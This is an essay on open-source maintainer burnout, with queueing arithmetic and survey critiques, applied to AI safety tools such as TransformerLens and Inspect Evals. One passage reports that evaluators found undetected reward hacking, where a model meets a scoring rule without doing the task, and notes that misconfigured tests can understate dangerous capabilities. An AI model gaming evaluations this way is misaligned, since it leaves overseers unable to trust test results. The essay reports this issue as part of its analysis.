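# Maintainer burnout and user demand in open-source software, and what they warn of for AI safety tools

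## What maintainers do and which tools alignment researchers depend on

Open-source software comes with a licence that lets anyone use, read, change and share its code. Much of it depends on one or a few maintainers, who decide what goes into the code and respond to users. Maintainer burnout is the lasting exhaustion and withdrawal that some of them develop in that role. When a maintainer stops working, the project may stall, which can affect other software that depends on it. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, also use open-source tools, some of which are maintained by very small teams. TransformerLens, a library for studying the internal workings of language models, has two listed maintainers.

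### Maintainers, contributors and users

A project's code usually sits in a public repository, a shared store that keeps every past version, often on the website GitHub. Open Source Guides' *Why contribute to open source?*, a handbook for newcomers, distinguishes authors, owners, maintainers, contributors and community members, though one person may have several of these roles. The important distinction for burnout is who has authority over the code, as a maintainer does. A contributor is anyone who sends the project something, with or without that authority. Contributions need not be code. The handbook cites research by Igor Steinmacher and colleagues in which documentation, such as typo fixes and translations, made up 28% of casual contributions. A user may only run the software and never write to anyone.

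Maintainers may have few formal powers that other contributors lack. Under OpenStreetMap's *Project Roles*, anyone may review a proposed change to the mapping project's code, but only maintainers may merge it, which means making it part of the project. Maintainers also do whatever work nobody else has done. Matthew Rocklin, who has written a guide to the role, describes someone who reviews an important contribution when no other reviewer turns up and fixes an important bug when no other programmer will. His advice assumes that somebody pays the maintainer for about a quarter of their time, on a project with perhaps 10 to 50 issues and contributions a day. That is two hours of an eight-hour day, so a maintainer who handled every item alone would have roughly two to twelve minutes for each.

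### One bug report, from issue to release

According to the TransformerLens project page, a user who has a problem should first search the existing issues and open a new one if none of them answers it. Issues are public messages in which users report bugs, ask questions or request features. In *Qwen gives nonsensical output when used on 'mps'*, for example, the user mistovek016 reported that the language model Qwen produced mainly Chinese gibberish on a MacBook's graphics chip but behaved normally on a cloud machine, and pasted in the code.

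Next, somebody triages the report, judging whether it is valid and how urgent it is before anyone works on a fix. Triaging a bug starts with reproducing it, according to OpenSauced's *How to Handle Open Issues and Pull Requests*. This can be laborious. The MacBook report requires a Mac, and the cause might be in the user's own script, in TransformerLens, or in the Apple-specific code underneath. The person doing triage then records the judgment with labels. In an early-2025 listing from Ecosyste.ms' *Issues*, an index of public projects, a complaint that a large Llama model does not work has the labels "complexity-moderate" and "implementation-inaccuracy".

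Rocklin recommends greeting the waiting user straight away, even when the maintainer has no answer yet, and his sample reply promises to check back by Thursday. One report can therefore interrupt a maintainer several times before anyone changes any code.

The person who reported the bug, another contributor or the maintainer may write the fix. *Fixing open issues in TransformerLens* describes how Anthony Duong took on several issues as a four-week project for an alignment course in 2024, his first time contributing to open source. Whoever writes the fix submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer must review before accepting or refusing it. Under TransformerLens' *Contributing* guide, most pull requests go to a development copy of the code. Only maintainers make pull requests against the released version, and contributors who want to start from it have to ask. Contributors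 also need to run the formatting and type checks by hand, or the project's automated checks fail.

The Open Source Guides handbook lists four possible outcomes for a pull request: no response, a request for changes, refusal or acceptance. If the contributor abandons it after a request for changes, the maintainer is left to complete the half-finished fix or close the pull request.

Then someone has to release the fix, or users who install the packaged version never get it. Bryce Meyer set out the routine in *TransformerLens 2.0* when he became the project's primary maintainer. Most changes wait until there are enough to justify a release, but a fix for a bug in the current release goes straight into the main code and a new release follows at once. A maintainer writes the release notes from the pull request descriptions. TransformerLens' *Releases* page lists a typical example, version 2.8.1,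 which included a fix by the contributor Hzfinfdu for how the library ran Llama 3.1 models.

The *Technical Contribution Guide* for Inspect Evals, a collection of tests for AI models, describes a first review by a language model, followed by a human review that contributors can expect within a couple of days. By November 2026, however, the project accepted pull requests only from contributors it had approved in advance, according to the notes to *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). Everyone else files an issue with logs that demonstrate the fault and leaves the fix to approved contributors.

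Users don't pay for any of this work. Contributors give their own time or an employer's. Meyer was working part-time on TransformerLens when he described the routine and hoped to go full-time, while a London nonprofit, Generality Labs, maintains Inspect Evals. In both projects, a user can file an issue in a few minutes, and the work of dealing with it falls to someone else.

Most of these steps (answering, reproducing, reviewing, repairing and releasing) are support work. Feature work adds something the software could not do before, such as handling a new family of models. Meyer's version numbers separate the two by raising the middle number for a new feature and the last number for a bug fix. The first number changes only when something is removed and users may have to rewrite their code. Each feature also creates support work, because it brings its own questions and bugs later. A contributor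 can send in code that handles a new model and never return, leaving the maintainers to look after it. The Open Source Guides handbook tells newcomers whose ideas are refused that "maintainers have to live with your decision longer than you will."

### What burnout means

The World Health Organization describes burnout as a syndrome "resulting from chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed". WHO's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) gives it three dimensions:

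- exhaustion or a lack of energy;
- growing mental distance from the job, or negative and cynical feelings about it;
- reduced professional efficacy, meaning that the person gets less done or does it less well.

The WHO does not class burnout as a medical condition, and it applies the term only to work. This makes the term awkward for open-source maintainers, who may have no employer or contract. Calling a volunteer burned out means counting the project as a job. That seems reasonable for someone who triages issues, reviews code and publishes releases every week, but it stretches the definition.

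Researchers mostly measure burnout with questionnaires. Two recur, and the better known is the Maslach Burnout Inventory. Its General Survey, which *Intercultural communication competence and job burnout in MNC employees* dates to 1996, extends the original from care work and teaching to most other occupations. It has separate scales for exhaustion, cynicism and professional efficacy, and respondents rate how often each statement applies to them, from never to every day. *The Impact of Career Plateau on Job Burnout in the COVID-19 Pandemic* quotes statements from a 16-item version, including "I feel used up at the end of a work day" for exhaustion and "I doubt the significance of my work" for cynicism.

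The Oldenburg Burnout Inventory also has 16 statements, eight on exhaustion and eight on disengagement, with four levels of agreement. One disengagement statement in *Workplace Mental Health Status Among Academic Staff* is positive, "I always find new and interesting aspects in my work", so disagreeing with it counts towards burnout. Exhaustion covers physical and mental tiredness as well as emotional tiredness. The inventory has no efficacy scale because, as *Burnout of Greek Teachers* explains, it treats a loss of efficacy as a possible consequence of burnout. The two inventories agree fairly well but are not interchangeable. Their overall correlations are above 0.70, according to *Relationships between burnout, turnover intention, job satisfaction, job demands and job resources*, a study of mental health staff in Australia.

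Neither score is a diagnosis. *The physical activity paradox* notes that clinicians cannot use the Maslach inventory to identify burnout as an overall syndrome. A survey that asks programmers whether they have ever "felt burned out" is even less precise, because each respondent decides what the phrase means.

"Disengagement" also has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In the Oldenburg inventory, it means an attitude of distance from the work and its content. In studies of project records, it means that an established contributor has stopped or sharply cut back, whatever the reason. A person can have the attitude for a year while still merging pull requests.

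Several ordinary experiences can look like burnout from outside. A maintainer under stress may have a miserable week after a bad release and recover by the next. The World Economic Forum's *Wellbeing and Mental Health* (2019) reads the WHO definition as covering only deep, long-term stress that neither the sufferer nor the employer has dealt with. Boredom could raise a disengagement score, since bored maintainers, like burned-out ones, find nothing new in the work, but it doesn't necessarily bring exhaustion. People also leave projects because they change jobs, finish a degree or stop using the software. The Australian study rightly measured burnout and the intention to leave a job separately, because people may stay while burned out or leave while content. Departures look the same in a public repository whether or not the person was burned out.

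### The tools alignment researchers use

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained model produces its answers. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer until it can predict the next word. Interpretability libraries let a researcher record those numbers, change some of them and see what happens to the output. Evaluation frameworks work from the outside. They put a model through a fixed set of questions or tasks and score what it does, so that different teams can run the same test on different models. Five tools matter most here:

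- TransformerLens loads open language models and lets researchers store, edit, remove or replace their activations while the model runs.
- SAELens trains and analyses sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a model's activations as a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time.
- nnsight gives access to activations in the standard versions of models published through Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and the code to run them, without rewriting those models first.
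- UK AISI's *Inspect*, a framework created by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), supplies the parts of an evaluation: the questions, the procedure for putting them to a model, and the scoring.
- Inspect Evals is a companion collection of more than 200 ready-made evaluations that run on Inspect.

Alignment researchers depend heavily on open-source tools such as TransformerLens and Inspect. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, calls TransformerLens a key practical tool for interpretability experiments. In UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, describes Inspect as "absolutely central" to its evaluations. The same announcement reports that Apollo Research, another testing organisation, gave up its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect. Apollo Research's *Apollo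 is adopting Inspect* argues that one robust shared implementation serves everyone better than several parallel ones. That is probably right, but a fault in a shared tool can affect many teams at once.

### Why a fault can mislead as well as delay

Some faults stop the program with an error, and the researcher loses time filing an issue and waiting. With others, the program finishes but returns a wrong number.

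Dumas (2025) reports in *nnterp* that a mid-2025 update to Hugging Face's model code changed what the layers of Qwen and Llama models return, from a tuple (a short list of separate items) to a single block of numbers. Interpretability code often takes the first item of the tuple. When given a block, the same code can take its first slice instead, without raising an error. Dumas says this caused silent bugs in many experiments. His library, which adds a common interface to nnsight, checks the shape of each layer's output whenever it loads a model, and these checks detected the change on the first day.

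Small numerical faults are harder to see. TransformerLens should reproduce the original model's outputs almost exactly, but tiny differences are normal because computers round. According to TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* guide, a real bug and accumulated rounding can look identical at that scale. Repeating the comparison at much higher precision distinguishes them, because rounding error shrinks about a hundred-million-fold while a bug stays the same size. One recurring bug in the guide's list is a wrong setting for how the model tracks each word's position. Version 2.8.1 corrected that setting for Llama 3.1, so anyone who had studied those models through an earlier version was examining something slightly different from the model named in their paper.

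Fixing an evaluation can make comparisons between models misleading. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives an example, with illustrative numbers, using MLE-Bench, a test built from machine-learning competitions. GPT-4o scores 0.909. The team then upgrades Inspect Evals and GPT-5 scores 0.955, an apparent gain of 0.046. But the upgrade also lengthened the time limit. The gap is 0.035 when both models run on the new version and 0.031 when both run on the old one. All three gaps are within the test's sampling error, so none supports a strong conclusion. Because upgrades can distort comparisons in this way, the project gives a task a new version number whenever a change could affect its results.

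In 2025, eight staff members of the British and American government AI institutes sent the Inspect Evals team detailed feedback, summarised on Manifund's *Inspect Evals* funding page. Besides crashes, they reported badly configured tools and undetected reward hacking, where a model satisfies the scoring rule without doing the task. Badly configured tools can make a model look less capable than it is, which is falsely reassuring in a test for dangerous abilities. Undetected reward hacking has the opposite effect, because the model gets credit for work it didn't do.

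Users often don't notice silent faults, so they don't report them. Finding these faults takes tests, careful review and people with time to question numbers that look plausible. An overloaded maintainer can put that work off for months without a single complaint.

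## Why requests can outrun the people who answer them

Overload depends on both the requests that arrive and the people available to handle them. Occupational psychologists have a general model of how the two combine to cause burnout in paid jobs, and it applies fairly well to open source. Simple arithmetic shows why a small rise in requests can leave a project badly behind when it had been keeping up comfortably.

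### Demands and resources

The job demands–resources model divides working conditions into demands and resources. According to the definitions quoted in *A longitudinal path analysis of the reciprocal and cyclical relationships*, demands take sustained physical or mental effort, while resources help people reach their goals, reduce the demands on them or help them develop. *No Job Demand Is an Island* lists workload, emotional demands and role conflict as examples of demands, and social support, feedback and variation as examples of resources.

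Job demands drain energy, which harms health if it goes on long enough. Job resources sustain motivation, and people who lack them tend to withdraw. Demerouti, Bakker and colleagues (2001), in *The Job Demands–Resources Model of Burnout*, tested the model on workers in human services, industry and transport. In all three groups, high demands were associated mainly with exhaustion, and a lack of resources mainly with disengagement, or distancing oneself from the work. These associations don't prove that reducing demands would reduce exhaustion. But the researchers used observers' ratings of working conditions as well as the workers' own, which makes it less likely that exhausted workers were simply describing their jobs more harshly.

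Resources can also soften the effect of demands, more reliably when they match the type of strain. This suggests that a second reviewer would help a maintainer with a backlog of pull requests more than a donation would, and that neither would help much with abusive messages.

Sanko, Tian and Guizani (2026), in *BurnRiSc*, apply the model to open source, which they call close to a worst case for burnout. Users can make unlimited requests for free. No manager can move work from an overloaded maintainer to someone else, no organisation can notice a decline, and maintainers often aren't paid enough to justify the workload.

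"Worst case" is a little strong, because volunteer maintainers have a lot of autonomy. *From Gains to Strains* (2025), which applies the same model to software developers adopting generative AI, counts autonomy and organisational support as the two components of job resources. Volunteers have little organisational support, but they can ignore a request in a way that a call-centre worker can't. In practice this freedom has limits. Geiger, Howard and Irani (2021) point out in *The Labor of Maintaining and Scaling Free and Open-Source Software Projects* that GitHub displays the number of open issues prominently on a project's front page, which puts the project's reputation at stake. The worst-case description also fits less well where an employer pays the maintainers and can reassign work.

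Bakker and Demerouti (2024), in *Job Demands–Resources Theory*, discuss whether a resource can also be a demand. User requests look like an example. Geiger and colleagues found that maintainers of new projects took the first request for help as a sign of success, while those of large projects described user support as a never-ending chore. The requests may be much the same in both cases, but large projects get many more of them.

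### Why free copying doesn't help the maintainer

Nadia Eghbal, who has studied open source for the Ford Foundation and GitHub, explains the imbalance in economic terms in her book *Working in Public*. One more person can download a library without leaving less of it for anyone else, but she compares producing the code to a commons, a shared resource that people can use up, "where attention is the rivalrous resource" (quoted in *notes on eghbal working in public*, 2020). An hour that a maintainer spends on one user's question isn't available for another's.

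A maintainer's workload therefore depends on how many users ask for attention, not on how many there are. Fifty people with questions can fill a week, while a million downloads by people who never get in touch add almost no work. Eghbal, quoted in *Making is Show Business now* (2020), blames "excessive participation from users vying for a maintainer's attention" for making the work untenable.

In Chokshi and Eghbal's *Learning from Open Source Communities* (2022), a podcast interview, she adds that the pleasure of making something and the reputation it brings come early. After a few years everyone already knows who created the project, so maintaining it brings little extra credit, but the work continues and sometimes grows. In terms of the job demands–resources model, a successful project's demands can increase while its resources decline.

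### What happens as a queue fills up

A simple queue shows how fast things can go wrong. Suppose requests arrive at an average rate of λ (lambda) a week and one maintainer can complete μ (mu) a week. If λ is below μ, the average time from a request's arrival to its completion is

1 / (μ − λ) weeks.

The wait depends on the gap between the two rates, so it rises slowly at first and then very steeply. With an illustrative capacity of 20 requests a week:

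| Requests per week (λ) | Share of time busy | Average time to completion | Average number open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.7 days | 1 |
| 16 | 80% | 1.75 days | 4 |
| 18 | 90% | 3.5 days | 9 |
| 19 | 95% | 7 days | 19 |
| 21 | 100% | no stable average | grows by about 1 a week |

Going from 16 requests to 19, an increase of about a fifth, quadruples the wait. At 21, the backlog grows by roughly 50 requests a year, with no upper limit.

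People sometimes have to wait for answers even when the maintainer has spare time overall, because requests come unevenly. A maintainer can't use a quiet Tuesday to answer questions that nobody will ask until Friday, so busy spells leave a queue. The less spare time the maintainer has, the longer each queue takes to clear.

*Metrics of Risk Associated with Defects Rediscovery* (2011) shows the same curve in a model of a software support team, based on the actual intervals between its requests. Eight people would be busy 98.2% of the time, and the average request would take 26.3 working days. Adding two people would cut that to 2.9 days, and adding two more would cut it only to 2.2.

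The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Requests arrive at random and independently of each other, at a steady average rate.
- Handling times vary in a particular way (an exponential distribution), with many short jobs and a few long ones.
- One person handles requests one at a time, in order of arrival.
- Nobody gives up waiting, and capacity never changes.

None of these assumptions quite holds. A faulty release brings a burst of reports about the same bug, which lengthens the wait. Some jobs take far longer than the formula allows for. Some users give up, which shortens the queue without helping them.

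Fixed capacity is the least realistic assumption. *S-DABT* (2022), which proposes a method for assigning bugs to developers, notes that capacity is hard to estimate in open source because some developers are volunteers or work part-time. Capacity may also fall as the backlog grows. If 19 requests arrive each week and exhaustion cuts a maintainer's capacity from 20 a week to 18, the backlog keeps growing and the wait, previously a week, grows with it, even though users are asking for no more than before.

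Real trackers often look overloaded by this measure. *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (Stucke, 2026) analysed 2,000 issues from Apache Software Foundation projects and 2,000 bugs from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. About 94% of the Apache issues and nearly all the Mozilla bugs entered queues where work arrived at least as fast as people completed it. Issues in those queues took roughly three times as long to resolve as issues in shrinking queues.

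This is good evidence that growing backlogs are common, but weaker evidence that the developers are overworked. Completion rates measure what developers did, which may be less than they could have done, so a relaxed team that leaves trivial reports open for years would also look overloaded.

Prioritizing issues by severity helps only some users. In Stucke's simulation, handling the most severe Apache issues first cut critical issues' time in the queue by an estimated 227 days. Total output stayed the same, so less urgent issues waited longer.

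### Repeat messages

Some requests come from people who have already asked. Call-centre researchers study this because managers who ignore repeat calls misjudge how many calls to expect, and so hire too many or too few staff. *Retrial Queueing Models* (2019), a survey of this research, describes callers who can't get through, or who hang up after waiting too long, and then ring again. Some callers also ring back after getting an answer.

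Ding, Remerova and colleagues (2013), in *Fluid Approximation of a Call Center Model with Redials and Reconnects*, worked out how returning people add to demand. If a share q of the people served come back each time, λ fresh requests become λ/(1 − q) in total. With 16 fresh requests a week and one person in five returning, the total is 16 + 3.2 + 0.64 + … = 20. A maintainer who can answer 20 requests a week would seem to have a fifth of the week free, but in fact has no slack. Even if only one person in ten returns, the average wait for each message rises from 1.75 days to just over three.

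The comparison with open source is imperfect. An "any news?" comment takes less time to handle than a new bug report, so counting it as a full request overstates the load. However, Ding and colleagues assume that a caller's chance of trying again doesn't depend on how long they have waited. Users of a slow project probably send more reminders, and more of them run into the same unfixed bug and report it again, so delay would create some of the work that causes further delay.

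New requests can also increase for reasons outside the project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains parts of Linux, has had many more bug reports to handle because of AI, according to IT Brew's *The challenge of continuity in open-source development* (2026).

### When a pull request saves time

Outside contributors could in principle add capacity, but somebody has to review what they send. Suppose that a review costs the maintainer r hours, that an accepted change saves v hours of work the maintainer would otherwise have done, and that the chance of acceptance is p. Reviewing saves time on average only when

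p·v > r.

If reviewing a pull request takes one hour and an accepted change saves three, reviewing saves time overall only when more than a third of pull requests are accepted. Out of ten, three acceptances save nine hours for ten hours of reviewing, and four save twelve. Researchers have measured falling acceptance rates since AI-generated contributions spread, and such a fall can make outside help take more time than it saves, even when the accepted changes are as good as ever. Eghbal calls contributions that take more than they give back "extractive contributions". According to *Notes on Working in Public*, a reader's summary of her book, they are worth less to a project than whatever else the maintainer could have done with the time.

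The threshold depends heavily on how long it takes to spot a bad contribution. If a good change still takes an hour to review but a maintainer can recognise a useless one in ten minutes, reviewing is worthwhile as long as more than one pull request in thirteen is acceptable. If the useless ones look plausible enough to need the full hour, the threshold rises back to one third.

Somebody also has to look after donated code for years. Geiger and colleagues call such code "free as in puppies", a phrase they borrow from research on citizen science. If each accepted change eventually takes an hour to maintain, the net saving in the first example falls from three hours to two, and half the pull requests have to be acceptable. A feature the maintainer would never have written saves no time at all, although users may be glad to have it.

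The inequality leaves out that benefit to users and the value of training contributors. A maintainer may spend an hour on a poor first attempt because its author could become a colleague. Suppose only one pull request in five is acceptable, so that each one-hour review loses 0.4 hours on average. If one review in 200 produces a regular helper who saves the project 100 hours, that adds half an hour per review, slightly more than the loss. Rejecting every contribution below the threshold could therefore save time this year but leave nobody to take over later.

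Maintainers can't tell in advance which newcomers will stay. In *The rise of few-maintainer projects* (Increment, 2019), Eghbal reports that Mike McQuaid, who maintains the package manager Homebrew, suggests helping them in stages. First-time contributors get documentation, second-time contributors get a dedicated review, and only those who return after that get a serious share of a maintainer's time. This seems sensible, though it could put off promising beginners who need help with their first attempt.

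### Do more users bring more helpers?

The main objection to this argument is that as a project gains users, enough of them should become helpers to handle the added requests. Geiger and colleagues' interviewees described people who first asked for support and later became co-maintainers. Users can also answer one another's questions without involving a maintainer.

Whether this is enough depends on how many requests users send and how many the helpers can handle. Suppose that every 1,000 users send 16 requests a week, and that the original maintainer can handle 20. Without helpers, the project reaches its limit at 1,250 users. Now suppose that four in every 1,000 users become helpers, and that each handles two requests a week, after subtracting those the maintainer can't handle while supervising the helper. The limit doubles to 2,500 users. It disappears only if every 1,000 users supply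 at least eight such helpers, who can handle all 16 requests.

If helpers keep up, growth is an advantage. Doubling both rates in the simple queue, to 32 requests and a capacity of 40, halves the average wait to less than a day. Requests per user may also fall over time as documentation improves and old answers become easy to find.

In the interview with Chokshi, Eghbal distinguishes "federations" such as Linux, which gain many contributors as well as many users, from "stadiums", which gain users but have only one or a few people doing the work. Linux also lets the maintainers of its subsystems choose which changes to accept, and its founder, Linus Torvalds, generally trusts their choices. If only one person in a project may merge code, having many people answer questions frees up some of that person's time but doesn't get pull requests reviewed.

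The figures in Increment suggest that many popular projects are closer to stadiums, where a few maintainers serve many users. A 2015 study found that nearly two thirds of popular GitHub projects had just one or two maintainers. A 2016 study found that nearly half of all contributors had contributed only once, and that these people made less than 2% of commits (saved changes to the code). The game engine Godot received 9,471 issues in 2018, or about 182 a week, and listed two core developers. Open Source Security (2025) uses data from npm, the main store of JavaScript packages, to dispute the belief that important projects have plenty of maintainers. Counts of commits and core developers miss people who only answer questions, so these figures probably understate the help available, but they don't show that the number of helpers grows in proportion to the number of users.

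Helpers also need the right skills and some time to spare. Stucke modelled projects within an organisation sharing capacity for critical issues, with each project lending at most a quarter of its capacity. In the model, the share of critical issues that developers could handle rose from 12.8% to 98.1% at Qt, which makes tools for building applications. It stayed at 14.2% at the database maker MariaDB, because the people with relevant experience were already too busy.

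Growth in users relieves a project only if enough of them become helpers, are able and allowed to do the work that is in short supply, and arrive before the maintainer gives up. Large projects such as Linux have managed this, but a project with two maintainers shouldn't count on it.

### Predictions

If this account is right, several things should show up in the evidence:

- Maintainers with more requests and more hostile messages should report more exhaustion. Those with little support or recognition should report more disengagement, even where the workload is moderate.
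- Response times should climb steeply as a project nears capacity, well out of proportion to the rise in requests. Adding one capable maintainer at that point should help much more than adding one to a project with time to spare.
- Projects whose users multiply while the number of people with merge rights stays the same should build up backlogs. Projects that share authority as they grow should cope better.
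- Maintainers who receive many plausible but unusable pull requests should start restricting who can send them. Inspect Evals, which now accepts pull requests only from approved contributors, fits this prediction, although a project could adopt such a rule for other reasons, such as security.

This account would be doubtful if maintainers of quiet, well-supported projects burned out as often as those of busy, poorly supported ones. It would also be much weaker if most maintainers who quit had been keeping up with requests and left for a new job or interest.

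## What surveys say about why maintainers quit

Most people who leave open-source projects say that their job or life changed. Far fewer blame users' demands, which weakens the idea that maintainers quit because requests overwhelm them. However, the surveys tend to miss the people most likely to have burned out, and people often misread their best-known figure.

### Tidelift's three surveys

Tidelift is a company that paid maintainers and sold businesses information about how securely those maintainers developed their software. It surveyed maintainers in early 2021, late 2022 and mid-2024. For the second survey, Tidelift (2023) recruited people through its email lists and social media, and used only the answers of those who maintained at least one project and answered most of the questions. One question was "Have you quit or considered quitting maintaining a project?"

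| | Early 2021 | Late 2022 | Mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 378 | 339 | 437 |
| Had quit a project | about a quarter | 22% | 22% |
| Had only considered quitting | about a third | 36% | 38% |
| Either | 59% | 58% | 60% |
| Disliked the lack of pay | 49% | 52% | 50% |
| Felt unappreciated | 40% | not offered | 48% |
| Said the role added to their stress | 45% | 54% | 43% |

The first row for quitting in 2021 depends on how one reads *Finding #5* (Grams, 2021), which reports that 59% had quit or considered quitting and that "only a quarter of them" had followed through. Taken literally, that would be about 15% of respondents. But the next report shows no share changing by more than four points since 2021, so Grams probably meant a quarter of all respondents. For 2024, *Almost half of maintainers feel underappreciated and like the work is thankless* (Grams) gives a total of 60%,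 which *Many open source maintainers quit* (Lippert) divides into 22% and 38%.

These totals are weaker evidence about departures than they look, because nearly two thirds of the people counted in the late-2022 figure had only considered quitting. Some may have spent months planning to leave, while others may have considered it only during one bad evening.

The question also covers any project at any time, and 84% of the late-2022 respondents maintained at least two. Suppose a maintainer has a 10% chance of wanting to drop any given project. Someone with eleven projects then has a 69% chance (1 − 0.9¹¹) of answering yes, without being any unhappier than someone with one. In the 2021 survey, over two thirds of people with more than ten projects answered yes. Overload could explain that, but so could having more projects they might want to drop.

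A bigger problem is that everyone in the last two samples still maintained something. A person who ran one project, burned out and gave up open source didn't qualify. The 22% who had quit had dropped one project but still maintained another, and they may well have been coping better than those who left for good.

### What the 44% refers to

Tidelift also asked for "the key reasons you quit or considered quitting" and let people tick all that applied. The last column below gives the late-2022 answers, converted to shares of everyone who answered the question about quitting.

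| Reason | 2021, of those who quit or considered it | Late 2022, of those who quit or considered it | Late 2022, of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other priorities in life and work | 60% | 54% | 31% |
| Lost interest | 45% | 51% | 30% |
| Burnout | 50% | 44% | 26% |
| Too little pay | 32% | 38% | 22% |
| Took too much time | 44% | 36% | 21% |
| Didn't enjoy the work | 31% | 34% | 20% |
| Overwhelmed by users' demands | 28% | 27% | 16% |

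The conversion is necessary because Tidelift put this question only to people who had quit or considered quitting. The report's text makes this clear, as does Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real*, which republishes the findings. The charts are less clear. The chart of reasons gives a late-2022 sample of 265, which is the number who answered the earlier question about quitting. (The chart for that earlier question gives 349, more than the 339 people who took part, so it must have swapped the labels for the two years.) But a follow-up question to the people who had quit or considered it has a sample of 153, about 58% of 265, which fits the text.

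In the 2021 results, 59% of respondents had quit or considered quitting, and 60% gave other priorities as a reason, so the 60% must be a share of that group rather than of all respondents.

So roughly 67 of the 265 people, or about a quarter, gave burnout as a reason for leaving or considering leaving. The common claim that 44% of maintainers are burned out is wrong. tianpan.co's *60% of OSS Maintainers Are Unpaid, 44% Report Burnout* (2026) makes this mistake in its headline, although its text links the figure to people who had left or considered leaving.

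A quarter isn't a burnout rate either, because Tidelift didn't ask the other 43% the question, and some of them may have been exhausted but stayed in their roles. Tidelift also didn't ask when the burnout happened, so some of the 67 may have recovered years earlier.

Users' demands rank low on the list of reasons to quit, yet 37% of respondents in the same survey chose demanding users as something they disliked about the role. Many maintainers evidently dislike users' demands without wanting to quit over them. The list can't show which reason mattered most to each respondent, because people chose an average of 3.6 reasons.

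### Pay, thanks and stress

In both late 2022 and 2024, 60% of respondents called themselves unpaid hobbyists, though a fifth of the hobbyists in late 2022 did receive some income. According to Tidelift (2024), 44% of all respondents were hobbyists who would like some pay, and 16% were hobbyists who didn't want any.

Most hobbyists do maintenance part-time. In late 2022, 77% of hobbyists who wanted pay spent ten hours a week or less on it, while 81% of professional maintainers spent more than twenty. But ten hours a week is a lot to add to a full-time job, which nearly two thirds of all respondents had.

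Lack of pay was the most common complaint in 2024, just ahead of feeling unappreciated. The share of respondents who felt unappreciated rose from 40% in 2021 to 48% in 2024. None of these samples was random, so it's hard to know whether attitudes changed or different people answered. *Opinionated summary of Tidelift State of Open Source Maintainer report*, a forum post, notes that 45% of the 2024 respondents had been maintainers for more than ten years and that 86% lived in Europe or North America.

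The share of respondents who chose stress rose from 45% to 54% when Tidelift removed "feel underappreciated" from the list, and fell to 43% when the option returned. Grams is probably right to attribute the fall to the change in the list. This pattern suggests that people who can't find their exact complaint tick the nearest one, so small differences between reasons shouldn't carry much weight.

Tidelift also asked people who had quit or considered quitting what might have kept them going. Help finding an experienced co-maintainer tied with more income at 56%. In all, 64% chose that help, help finding someone to take over some of their projects, or both. For people short of time, a capable colleague seems at least as attractive as money.

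Tidelift had a commercial interest in businesses believing that unpaid maintainers were close to quitting and that payment would keep them. It disclosed that about 30% of respondents were its partners. The percentages don't look slanted towards its product, since other priorities, lost interest and burnout all came ahead of pay. The headlines are more of a problem, since "Maintainer burnout is real" introduced results in which burnout came third.

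The last of these surveys dates from mid-2024, so later changes need newer evidence, such as the Linux Foundation's 2026 survey.

### Where the 73% figure comes from

Discussions of maintainer burnout also cite a figure of 73% for developers who have experienced burnout. It comes from *The State of Developer Ecosystem 2023* (2023), a survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. The survey ran in June and July 2023 and asked, "Have you ever experienced burnout?"

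The survey sampled 26,348 developers from 196 countries and regions, according to JetBrains' *Methodology* (2023). The company recruited them through social media advertisements, referrals and its own channels. It weighted the answers to reduce the influence of its own customers, but warns that some bias probably remains.

The 73% therefore covers developers in general, including students and people out of work, over their whole careers, and doesn't separate out open-source maintainers. It's also a poor guide to how people feel now. In JetBrains' *Developers’ Lifestyles*, 27% of those who had ever burned out were often or always tired, compared with 12% of those who hadn't, but 31% of the burned-out group didn't often feel tired at work.

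### Why very active contributors stopped

*Why do People Give Up FLOSSing?* (Miller, Widder and colleagues, 2019) surveyed people who had stopped contributing. The researchers searched an archive of GitHub activity for contributors who had made at least 100 commits in each of three successive six-month periods, then no more than five in the next. They emailed the 702 who had public addresses one open question about "your reasons for reducing your contributions to GitHub projects", and 151 (21.5%) gave usable answers.

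The most common reasons were:

- a new job that didn't support open-source work (37 people);
- a change of role or project (25);
- lost interest (24);
- no time for personal reasons, which often meant marriage or children (23);
- leaving a job in which they had contributed to open source (16);
- a lack of peer support (16).

Reasons related to work or study were by far the most common. The paper's text gives 106 mentions of them and the rows of its table add up to 138, but they rank first on either count.

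No category covers users' demands, and the closest is lack of peer support. One respondent, whose company's project had attracted many users but few helpers, called the support burden "a good problem to have", though it reduced productivity and sometimes motivation.

Miller and colleagues asked an open question, which may explain part of the difference from Tidelift's results. Their respondents gave about 1.6 reasons each, less than half as many as Tidelift's. Someone who sees "overwhelmed by demands from users" on a list may tick it because it's true, even if they wouldn't have thought of it themselves. An open question is probably better for finding the main reason somebody left.

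Reasons for quitting also varied with when people worked. Those who did more than the average share of their work between 7am and 7pm on weekdays, and so were more likely to be paid for it by an employer, mostly gave occupational reasons. People who worked more on nights and weekends were more likely to be volunteers, and they mostly gave social reasons, which included lost interest, lack of peer support and lack of personal time. The biggest gap was in leaving a job that had involved open source, a reason given by 19% of one group, presumably the office-hours one, and by nobody in the other.

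The researchers also compared people by how much of their activity was support work, which they measured as the share involving issues and pull requests. Of those with a high share, 67% gave at least one occupational reason for quitting, compared with 72% of the rest. The researchers warn that the groups are too small for firm statistical conclusions. Still, the contrast between people who contributed during office hours and those who contributed on nights and weekends matters for small volunteer projects, because job changes seem to be most clearly the main reason for quitting among people whose employers paid for their contributions.

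The study's selection method probably also favours job changes, because it looked for people who stopped suddenly, as happens when someone starts a job that forbids or ignores open source. A maintainer who wears down over two years, making fewer commits each season, wouldn't qualify. The study didn't require people to have any authority over a project, so some had probably never had to deal with a user. And 22 answers came from people who had moved to private repositories or other platforms, who may have been working as hard as ever.

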